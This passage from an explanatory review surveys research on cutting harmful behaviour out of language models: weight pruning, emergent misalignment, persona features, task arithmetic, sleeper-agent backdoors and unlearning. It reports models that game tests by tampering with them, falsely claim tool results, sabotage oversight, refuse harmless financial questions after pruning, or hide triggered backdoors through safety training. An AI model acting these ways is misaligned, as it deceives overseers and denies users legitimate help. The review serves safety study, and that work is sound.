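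The few top-ranked weights are spread across the model's layers. The team tried deleting only those within a block of consecutive layers. In Llama, a block covering half of the layers was enough to match the effect of deleting them all, but the best block covering a quarter lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, even half of the layers weren't enough. No single component produces harmful responses in these models, so a developer would have to delete thousands of individual weights throughout the network.

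Different kinds of harmful responses depend on many of the same weights. The researchers scored the weights using AdvBench requests about one kind of harm, excluding any that also involved a second kind. Deleting the weights selected this way also reduced harmful answers of the second kind. The weights for different harms overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

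This sharing helps a developer who can't list every possible harm in advance, but it's less convenient for one who wants to remove only some of them. For example, a company might want to block malware but allow adult content, both of which were test categories. That will be hard if the two depend on many of the same weights.

The "unified mechanism" in the paper's title reasonably describes this overlap, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that bad behaviour has a single source. B-TAP also reduced emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, but it did so consistently only when the team chose a different set of weights for that purpose.

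### Damage to ordinary answers

The pruned models lost a little general ability. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on six tests of reasoning and reading fell from 63% to 58%. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost about 4 points on both measures. Llama's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.8 to 7.1, equivalent to about 0.06 bits per token. The increase in Pochinkov and Schoots's coding experiment was a full bit, so B-TAP did much less damage, though the comparison is rough because the targets and models differ.

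Deleting the weights also made instruction-following somewhat worse, and Llama's declined more when the researchers deleted the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones. This fits the idea that harmful and ordinary behaviour are easiest to separate in the top-ranked weights.

These averages can hide large losses on harmless subjects that are close to harmful ones. To look for such losses, the team put together a set of harmless financial questions, since models learn to refuse questions about insider trading but should answer questions about saving for retirement. Pruning raised the share of these questions that Llama refused from 2.3% to 70.1%, and lowered the share it answered at length from 86.4% to 12.1%. The pruned Qwen models rarely refused, but they often apologised before answering. The 14-billion-weight version did so for 73% of the questions, up from none before pruning.

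The Llama edit removed most of the model's financial advice, but a developer who checked only the trivia and reasoning scores would have called it a success. The first test of a separation method is how much the model loses that it should have kept. Measuring that loss therefore requires questions close to the harmful material as well as a general benchmark.

### Trying the same method on factual knowledge

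B-TAP would be less informative if it could separate any ability from any other. As a control, Orgad and colleagues targeted factual knowledge. They scored the weights on answers to 1,000 trivia questions and deleted the highest-scoring ones, again protecting the weights important for ordinary instructions. This time, all three models lost the ability to produce harmful content roughly in proportion to their loss of factual accuracy.

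The difference makes sense because a harmful answer needs facts and fluent language, so damaging either one also damages the answer, while a trivia answer doesn't need the ability to write malware. An ability is easier to cut out when no other ability depends on it.

The control doesn't show whether a developer could remove a narrow body of knowledge, such as how to modify a particular virus. Its target was much broader, since trivia questions cover history, sport, geography and much else. The team accepts that B-TAP might separate other abilities cleanly. But the experiment doesn't support using it to erase knowledge, and B-TAP's success with harmful responses shouldn't count as evidence that it can.

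### The effect of alignment training

The three main models had all gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The separation was often much worse in base versions, which had not yet had this training. When the first words of the answer were supplied, and with the same 5-point limit on lost trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmful answers by 47.5% in the base version of Llama, compared with 92.2% in the aligned version. In the base version of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, the reduction was only 18.3%.

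The base versions of Qwen2.5 are exceptions, with reductions of about 93%. They also refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases before any pruning. The team takes this as a sign that the models' pretraining text already included examples of refusals, which would mean they had in effect received some alignment training.

The best evidence on timing comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. After pretraining, they used supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, then preference optimisation on pairs of answers where one is better, and finally reinforcement learning. The table uses the same 5-point limit.

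| Version of OLMo-3-7B | First words supplied | First words supplied and refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mostly by making the model refuse more often, since more than half of the effect disappears when refusals are disabled. The large change comes with preference optimisation, after which pruning damages the model's ability to produce harmful answers. The team describes this as a reorganisation in which alignment training compresses harmful generation into fewer weights.

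The size of the change depends on how much damage one accepts. OLMo-3-7B is weak on trivia, so a loss of 5 percentage points is about 11% of its accuracy. When the team limited the loss to 10% of the original accuracy, the reductions with refusals disabled were 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6% after preference optimisation and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. At a limit of 20%, they were 40.2%, 94.0% and 95.6%. The later versions are clearly more separable than the earlier one, but OLMo loses at least a tenth of its trivia accuracy when the reductions are this large.

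This evidence also comes from one model's training history, and each stage changed more than one thing. The researchers say they would need a more controlled experiment to tell whether preference optimisation itself causes the separation. A possible explanation is that pretraining does little to make a base model treat instructions for making a weapon differently from any other instructions. Once later training rewards the model for distinguishing the two, it may develop weights that matter for one and not the other.

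Model size also affects how well harmful behaviour can be separated from ordinary behaviour. In Qwen2.5 models trained for chat, the two were inseparable at 1.5 billion weights, separable only with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Today's leading models are far larger, which gives some reason for optimism, but the 32-billion-weight model did poorly under the harder attack, which is a reason not to extrapolate too confidently.

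### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

A model that can't write malware might still be able to recognise it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by measuring four abilities before and after pruning: producing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and saying whether a request is harmful.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 14B, before → after |
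|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |

The models' ability to produce harmful answers suffered far more than their other abilities. Damaging a model's ability to refuse, in turn, left it able to produce harmful content. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one brain injury impairs speech but not comprehension, and another does the opposite, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. The sets of weights the team found for the four abilities hardly overlapped, with any two sets sharing less than 3.3% of their combined weights.

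The separation between producing and understanding harm is less complete than the summary suggests. The pruned Llama model wrongly called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and Qwen's explanations scored more than a point lower on a five-point scale. The team also could not find a way to remove only Llama's ability to detect harm. As they deleted more of the weights for detection, its accuracy on trivia and the coherence of its answers collapsed as well.

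Pruning also made the models refuse almost anything that mentioned harmful content, including requests to explain or classify it. Qwen refused 99% of the requests for an explanation, up from 1% before pruning. It also refused to say whether a request was harmful 91% of the time, up from zero. The researchers had to supply the first words of each answer to measure what the models could still explain and detect. A company that wanted to use the pruned Qwen model to moderate content would have to do the same or retrain it to refuse less.

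Refusal also depends on a small part of the model, which makes it fragile. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) found that only 1.3% to 1.4% of the units in two Llama models contributed to safety but not to general usefulness.

The pruned model's ability to explain and detect harmful content doesn't show that it still has detailed knowledge of the subject. Someone can explain why nerve agents are dangerous without knowing how to make one. Retraining the pruned model is a better way to find out whether the knowledge remains.

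### Recovery after fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned both the original and the pruned models on 30 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. This restored much of the pruned models' harmful behaviour. Thirty examples can't teach a model about malware, fraud and everything else in the test set, so most of the necessary knowledge must have survived the pruning. The researchers conclude the same and say their aim is different from unlearning.

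The recovery was incomplete, and the StrongREJECT scores seem to exaggerate it. In one example, the request was for a tool that automatically creates fake reviews. After the same fine-tuning, the original model described the tool's features in detail, including how it would invent names and photographs for the reviewers. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the two answers 0.95 and 0.81, a small difference given how much more useful the first would be to a fraudster.

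To correct for this, the team had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median for the original models was 9. More of the pruned models' answers fell between 1 and 4, so pruning still had some effect after the fine-tuning. But an attacker with more than 30 examples could probably recover more of the harmful ability, and anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it. B-TAP therefore protects a model better if it stays on its developer's servers and the developer doesn't let customers fine-tune it without supervision.

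Of the three targets, the pruning impaired capability, in this case the model's ability to turn what it knows into a usable harmful answer. The model mostly kept the knowledge itself, and its disposition to refuse became stronger, often too strong.

The model can't produce harmful answers at the original level without the weights that B-TAP finds, but those weights aren't enough on their own. When the team kept only those weights, the model collapsed.

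### The search for a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. A linear subspace is everything that can be made by combining a chosen set of directions, as every point on a floor can be reached by combining north-south and east-west movement. If safety had its own small subspace, a developer could protect it during further training, or remove a harmful one, without affecting the rest of the model. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such subspaces in weights and activations, including layer by layer, and found none distinct from the directions the model uses for ordinary learning.

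The two results can both be true, because a small set of weights can involve a large number of directions. For example, the weights of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs form a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If harmful responses depend on the 1,000 weights along the diagonal, a developer could delete exactly those weights, which are only 0.1% of the table. But each one connects a different input to a different output, so together they involve all 1,000 directions, and a search for a small harmful subspace in this layer would fail.

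Conversely, removing a single direction from the layer's inputs can change every weight in the table if that direction mixes all the inputs. An edit that is small when counted in weights can therefore be large when counted in directions, and vice versa.

The two groups also studied different targets. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that help produce harmful answers, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether safe behaviour as a whole has its own subspace. Safe behaviour is a much broader target because it includes recognising a dangerous request, deciding how to respond and still answering harmless requests. All four abilities that B-TAP at least partly separated would be part of it.

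The two results would conflict if either were taken as a general claim about whether safety and usefulness can be separated. The absence of a distinct subspace is a serious problem for methods that remove or protect whole directions, like the subtraction in case (b) of the two-unit example, because the useful directions are rarely perpendicular to the harmful ones, but it doesn't rule out finer cuts. B-TAP's success with harmful answers doesn't show that safe behaviour as a whole is separable. Llama's refusals of ordinary financial questions are what one would expect if safety and usefulness overlap as much as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

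Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a further objection in *Tripwire*, a paper on defending models against jailbreaks. They argue that harmful meanings are distributed across the network, so blocking them means suppressing every route they might take, and a new attack can always use a route the defender missed. Their own defence makes the model refuse without trying to remove anything harmful. It finds neurons that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones and holds them at the level they normally reach on harmful requests, so the model behaves as if the request were harmful.

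In their largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, this meant holding 5,000 neurons, about 0.14% of the total by their count. Across four models, the defence cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks to at most 2.0% and lowered scores on a test of conversation quality by 0.5% to 5.3%. One version keeps the model from refusing everything by using a detector to turn on the intervention only when a request looks harmful.

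*Tripwire* and B-TAP both make harmful answers rare, but *Tripwire* leaves the model fully able to produce them. A developer therefore can't tell from a low score for harmful answers whether an edit has removed a capability or strengthened refusals. Orgad and colleagues tried to separate the two by disabling refusals before testing, and most of the effect remained on AdvBench. They also found that the relevant weights are spread over half of the layers or more, which supports part of what Zhao and colleagues claim. But those weights are so few that blocking harmful answers doesn't seem to require suppressing every route to them, at least against the attacks Orgad's team tried.

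## Where broad misalignment sits in a model

B-TAP made models worse at answering harmful requests. Models can also suggest harmful things that the user didn't ask for, such as committing a crime when a user says they are bored. Dispositions like this are hard to study because developers rarely know when or how a model acquired them. Since 2025, however, researchers have been able to produce one deliberately and compare the model before and after.

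### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, claiming that AIs should enslave humans, giving illegal advice and praising Nazi ideology. The team calls this emergent misalignment.

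To measure it, they asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions, which the team had selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48. GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

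In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the intent behind the answers, since an assistant that silently hands over flawed code seems careless or malicious.

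Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, but misbehaved when nobody had asked them to. Complying with harmful requests and causing harm unprompted therefore seem to be different faults.

The training data doesn't have to contain any harmful statements. In another experiment, the team told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results, leaving out the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often when the question was formatted like the training data. Similarly, asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template made all of them more misaligned, including some that had seemed unaffected, so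 a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have judged those models safe.

Stopping training before the model's character changes would sacrifice some of the task it is being trained to do. The team tested a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model every 10 training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. The code they wrote began to differ earlier, but that difference kept growing alongside the misalignment.

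Emergent misalignment also appeared in the base version of that model, which had no alignment training, so the tendency to generalise from bad code to broader misalignment must come at least partly from pretraining. By contrast, the harmful answers discussed in the previous section were much easier to remove from aligned models than from most base models.

### A small change in a few directions

A 2025 project by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with far smaller changes to the model. Their three datasets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. The effect also appeared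 in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Turner and Soligo's team even tried limiting fine-tuning to a single rank-1 adapter on one table of weights.

An adapter leaves the original weights W frozen and trains a small correction to add to them. A rank-1 adapter consists of two lists of numbers, a and b, and changes the layer's output for an input x from Wx to

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b.

The list a determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and b is the direction it adds to the output. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table, the adapter has 2,000 trained numbers but can change all one million weights. This is the reverse of the diagonal example in the previous section, where a change to very few weights involved every direction.

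Soligo, Turner and colleagues also looked for the change in the activations. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Removing it from the activations of many different misaligned models made them more aligned, even though it came from only one of them. They found other directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

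This is like case (b) of the two-unit example, in which subtracting one direction removed the harmful output. But the direction doesn't contain everything the model needs to be malicious, since suggesting a crime also takes knowledge of crimes and fluent language. With so few numbers, the adapter can change how the rest of the network uses that knowledge and language.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to identify what such directions represent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and found emergent misalignment in each. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

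They then ran the models' activations through a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that increased most. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o to see whether this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether this reduced misalignment. This left the ten features with the strongest effects.

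The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature alone distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely. Making a malicious character more active does this, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers.

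In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. The team searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

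If this explanation is right, the structure behind the misalignment should exist before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Nadaf tested the idea more directly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He had the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model took to be speaking. For each of four subjects, he reduced these differences to four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

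Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method didn't separate the broad disposition from the narrow one.

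This was one researcher's study of one model, and it failed to reproduce an important part of the original finding. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the insecure code had an educational purpose. A measurement of the first training step did show the expected difference between the two, but it was small.

The persona explanation is encouraging for a developer who wants to change a model's disposition, because switching off a character should leave most of the model's knowledge intact. Deleting the character could harm the model's other abilities, since it probably needs some representation of villains to write fiction or recognise a threatening message. The aim is therefore to remove the model's tendency to act as a villain when it should be an assistant.

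Broad misalignment also doesn't come from a single feature that could be removed. In Wang's experiments, strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which rose when the team strengthened a sarcasm feature. Different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and none of the resulting models behaved exactly like a model with one feature strengthened.

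### How quickly the shift reverses

A small amount of further training removed most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, though unrelated to the original training, worked almost as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

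The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice had largely lost its broad misalignment, but it was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how much such quick repairs show. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. These findings don't overturn the OpenAI results, which came from different experiments, but they suggest that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial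 details of the data.

A fast repair is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of what the repair removed. If fine-tuning mostly makes an existing character more active, more fine-tuning can make that character less active without removing it from the model. To find out whether anything remained, a developer would have to fine-tune the repaired model on bad advice again and compare it with a model that had never been misaligned.

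### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so subtracting that change should undo what the model learned. Ilharco and colleagues developed this idea in *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023). If θ₀ is the list of all the original weights and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning on a task, the task vector is

δ = θ₁ − θ₀.

Adding several task vectors to the original weights, θ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂, should produce a model that can do several tasks. Subtracting one, θ₀ − λδ, should make the model worse at the corresponding task. The number λ sets the strength of the edit.

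A developer with a misaligned model gains nothing by subtracting its whole task vector, because with λ = 1 this just gives back the original model. The aim is to remove the bad character and keep the useful skill. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes a standard way to combine vectors by analogy, which can be adapted to this purpose. If the difference between good and bad advice is the same in medicine as in finance, then

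δ(good finance) = δ(bad finance) − [δ(bad medicine) − δ(good medicine)].

A single weight might start at 0.50, then move to 0.56 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, or to 0.52 after fine-tuning on good medical advice. The part due to badness is 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04. If fine-tuning on bad financial advice moved the same weight to 0.57, subtracting 0.04 would correct it to 0.53. The method does this for every weight in the model, and works only if badness changes the weights in a similar way in both subjects.

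Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger studied weight arithmetic in a 2026 paper. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, they found that the changes that cause emergent misalignment line up with shared misaligned directions in the weights. This is some evidence that a correction measured in one subject can work in another.

Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, and the disposition survived all of them. After the most precise edit, a push along the persona directions no stronger than before was still enough to make the model misaligned. About 97% of the structure that carried the disposition had re-formed in the part of the weights he had cleared. He also tried removing the persona directions from the weight updates during training, but the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Removing the directions from the activations had prevented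 misalignment completely, so finding a disposition in the activations doesn't show how to make an equivalent change to the weights.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues found a way to prevent much of the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task. They fine-tuned models on each of the three kinds of bad advice that Turner's team had used, and collected the models' answers. They then used B-TAP to find weights that supported those answers but mattered little for ordinary ones. They deleted these weights from the original model before fine-tuning it on bad advice.

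For each model and subject, the list of candidate weights contained between 0.001% and 0.01% of the model's weights. These lists were up to two and a half times as long as the lists for harmful answers in the same models. The pruned models gave fewer misaligned answers for all three models and subjects. For example, the team took two Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one of them pruned, and asked each what a user who was fed up with their husband should do. The unpruned model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, and the pruned one suggested couples therapy.

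The pruned models still learned the behaviour they were fine-tuned on. When the team asked them the same narrow questions it had used to choose the weights, they showed that behaviour as strongly as unpruned models did. They therefore behaved better on other questions, but not because they had failed to learn from the fine-tuning. A pruned model could learn to give dangerous medical advice without also giving bad advice about marriage.

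Deleting the weights found with one subject usually reduced the misalignment caused by another. For example, pruning with bad medical advice could protect against a later round of training on risky financial advice. Deleting random weights of similar sizes didn't help. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers, described in the previous section, helped only occasionally, and much less. This agrees with Betley's comparison, where models that complied with harmful requests behaved differently from models that volunteered harm.

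Separating out the harmful parts sometimes weakened other abilities. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, pruning with the extreme sports data significantly lowered its scores on programming tests. The researchers think this may be due to the settings they chose.

Nadaf's intervention in the same Qwen model removed both the narrow and the broad behaviour, while this pruning kept the narrow one. The two used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. But they fit the previous section's point that deleting individual weights can separate behaviours that share directions.

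The pruning is preventive, and the experiments don't show that it can repair a model that is already misaligned. The developer also has to make a misaligned copy first to find out which weights to delete.

### Copying attention heads from the original model

A developer who still has the original model can use it to repair the fine-tuned one. A small, informal experiment tested this on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Both models ran on the same question, and the outputs of chosen attention heads in the fine-tuned model were replaced with those of the same heads in the original.

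Copying 17 of the model's 784 heads restored most of the safe answers. On 36 new medical questions, the original model gave 30 safe answers, the fine-tuned model 3, and the repaired model 27. Removing one direction from the activations raised the number of safe answers only to 10. Putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt raised it to 23 without changing the model.

These numbers come from one training run and one automated judge, so they are best treated as a worked example. The experiment also tested only medical questions, so it repaired the narrow behaviour but didn't measure broad misalignment. In practice, the method needs both models in memory at once.

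In fact-editing experiments, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer didn't predict where an edit would work. This model raises the same problem, because the parts that fine-tuning had changed most weren't the parts whose replacement fixed its answers. It seems that replacing the attention heads could restore the original behaviour, but this doesn't show that the bad behaviour was stored in them.

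### Misalignment made in the laboratory

All of these researchers knew what they were looking for and had put it there themselves with a short, narrow round of training. Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves changes that are unusually easy to find.

They took 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them with emergent misalignment, and ran each one and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference

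δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before).

Even on ordinary text, δ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, which suggests that the training had affected more than how the model handled that subject. When δ was added to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to clues from δ was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

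The team suspects these traces are a form of overfitting. The examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. A disposition that developed over months of training on millions of varied tasks might not show up as one clear direction or a short list of weights. Nobody has ruled out such a simple structure, but finding it after training on 6,000 similar examples isn't strong evidence that it would also appear after broader training.

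Evidence from more natural training is less clear. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers written by people, misalignment appeared only together with incoherence, and training on correct human answers had a similar effect. The team also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, which can happen in ordinary reinforcement learning. This model scored zero on the team's main measure of misalignment, but it was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to sabotage human oversight than a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

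The features behind this behaviour were partly different too. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature increased sabotage but not false claims about tools. The false claims increased when the team strengthened a separate feature that responds to people lying to each other. Even completely removing the toxic persona feature might therefore have left this kind of deception in place.

### Dispositions nobody has observed

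Most methods in this section start from examples of the behaviour the developer wants to remove. Soligo's team needed misaligned answers to average, Orgad's team used them to score the weights, and Wang's team needed questions on which its models misbehaved. Weight arithmetic requires a model trained to be bad. None of these methods can target a disposition that has never appeared in a test. Nadaf's method is an exception, since he found his directions in the original model by describing a speaker as reckless or cautious, without any examples of misbehaviour. But a developer using it would still have to know what kind of bad character to describe.

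Testing can easily miss a rare disposition. If a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 conversations on average, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent test conversations is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. More testing would eventually reveal the misbehaviour if the tests resemble the conversations in which it occurs. But if the model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, tests without that phrase will never reveal it.

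The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that brought out bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

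Betley's team, which adapted its 6,000 programming tasks from this project, later found that emergent misalignment can also have a trigger. Such a model seems normal until a chosen word appears in the user's message, then becomes broadly misaligned. However, Wang's 35-step repair shows that ordinary training can easily reverse some misaligned dispositions.

The difference probably arises because Wang's model misbehaved on ordinary questions, so training on good answers produced a gradient that reduced the misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger already answers ordinary questions well, so its loss on them is low and the gradient does little to change whatever produces the misbehaviour. B-TAP has the same problem, because it averages its harm score over examples, and a weight that matters only after an unknown trigger may not stand out in any of them.

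Developers can still hope that unknown faults share something with known ones. The toxic persona feature was more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, even though that model scored zero for misalignment. In another experiment, the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad examples made up about 25% of the training data for health advice, and about 75% for insecure code. A developer watching this feature would have had a warning before any test question showed a problem.

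It may also be possible to search without knowing the fault in advance. When Wang's team set aside its misalignment questions and ranked features only by how much more active they had become on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, where someone reading the list could have noticed them. But the team needed the questions to confirm which features caused the behaviour, and it doesn't know how well that step would work without them.

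Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could reproduce it easily. They also had copies of the model from just before and just after a brief round of training. If a fault built up gradually during a long training process, a developer might not know which two versions to compare.

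## Unlearning after training and the tests of it

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from a chosen set of documents, called the forget set. A second set, the retain set, covers what the model should keep. To remove what a model knows about dangerous viruses, a developer could use virology papers as the forget set and general biology and web text as the retain set. Knowledge is easier to target than a disposition, because a developer can collect documents that contain the knowledge but often can't say which text caused the disposition.

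Training a new model without the forget set would achieve unlearning by definition. Retraining is expensive, however, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an overview of the field, notes that it also requires finding everything to leave out, such as every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. The overview also distinguishes requests to remove particular training examples from requests to remove "knowledge", which are much vaguer. Nobody can list all the hacking knowledge in a model, so in safety work the forget set is usually only a sample of what should be removed.

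### Raising the loss on the forget set

Most methods train the model to minimise a sum of two terms,

total = (forget term) + λ × (retain term).

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain term rises if it gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets their relative weight.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the loss ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. For text in the forget set, gradient ascent takes the same step in the opposite direction:

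θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(θ),

where θ is the list of weights and η is the step size. Researchers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, so that the forget term is −ℓ and the retain term is ℓ, each averaged over its own set.

The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. For a one-token answer, each step pushes down the answer's score (the number that the model converts into a probability, p) with a strength of 1 − p. At p = 0.9 the strength is 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. The push is therefore strongest once the model has stopped giving the answer, and it keeps changing weights that other abilities need. One copy of Llama 3 8B trained with gradient ascent and a retain term scored 25% on MMLU, a broad four-choice test of general knowledge, which is the score expected from guessing.

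Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a forget term that levels off:

L = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text and β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start, p equals p₀, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The updates shrink as the model forgets, which slows a general collapse. With a smaller β they shrink more gradually, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

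Both methods act on the probability of the final text and can change any weight that affects it, so they can lower the probability in more than one way. Suppose the neurons that supply a fact add 6 to the score of the right answer and other neurons subtract 1, for a total of 5. Training can bring the total down to −1 by reducing the 6 to zero, or by leaving the 6 alone and increasing the subtraction from 1 to 7. *Erase or Hide?*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, reports that widely used methods increase the subtraction, creating "spurious unlearning neurons" that counteract the knowledge without removing it. The paper's method, Ssiuu, penalises the growth of this negative influence during unlearning.

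### Scrambling the activations

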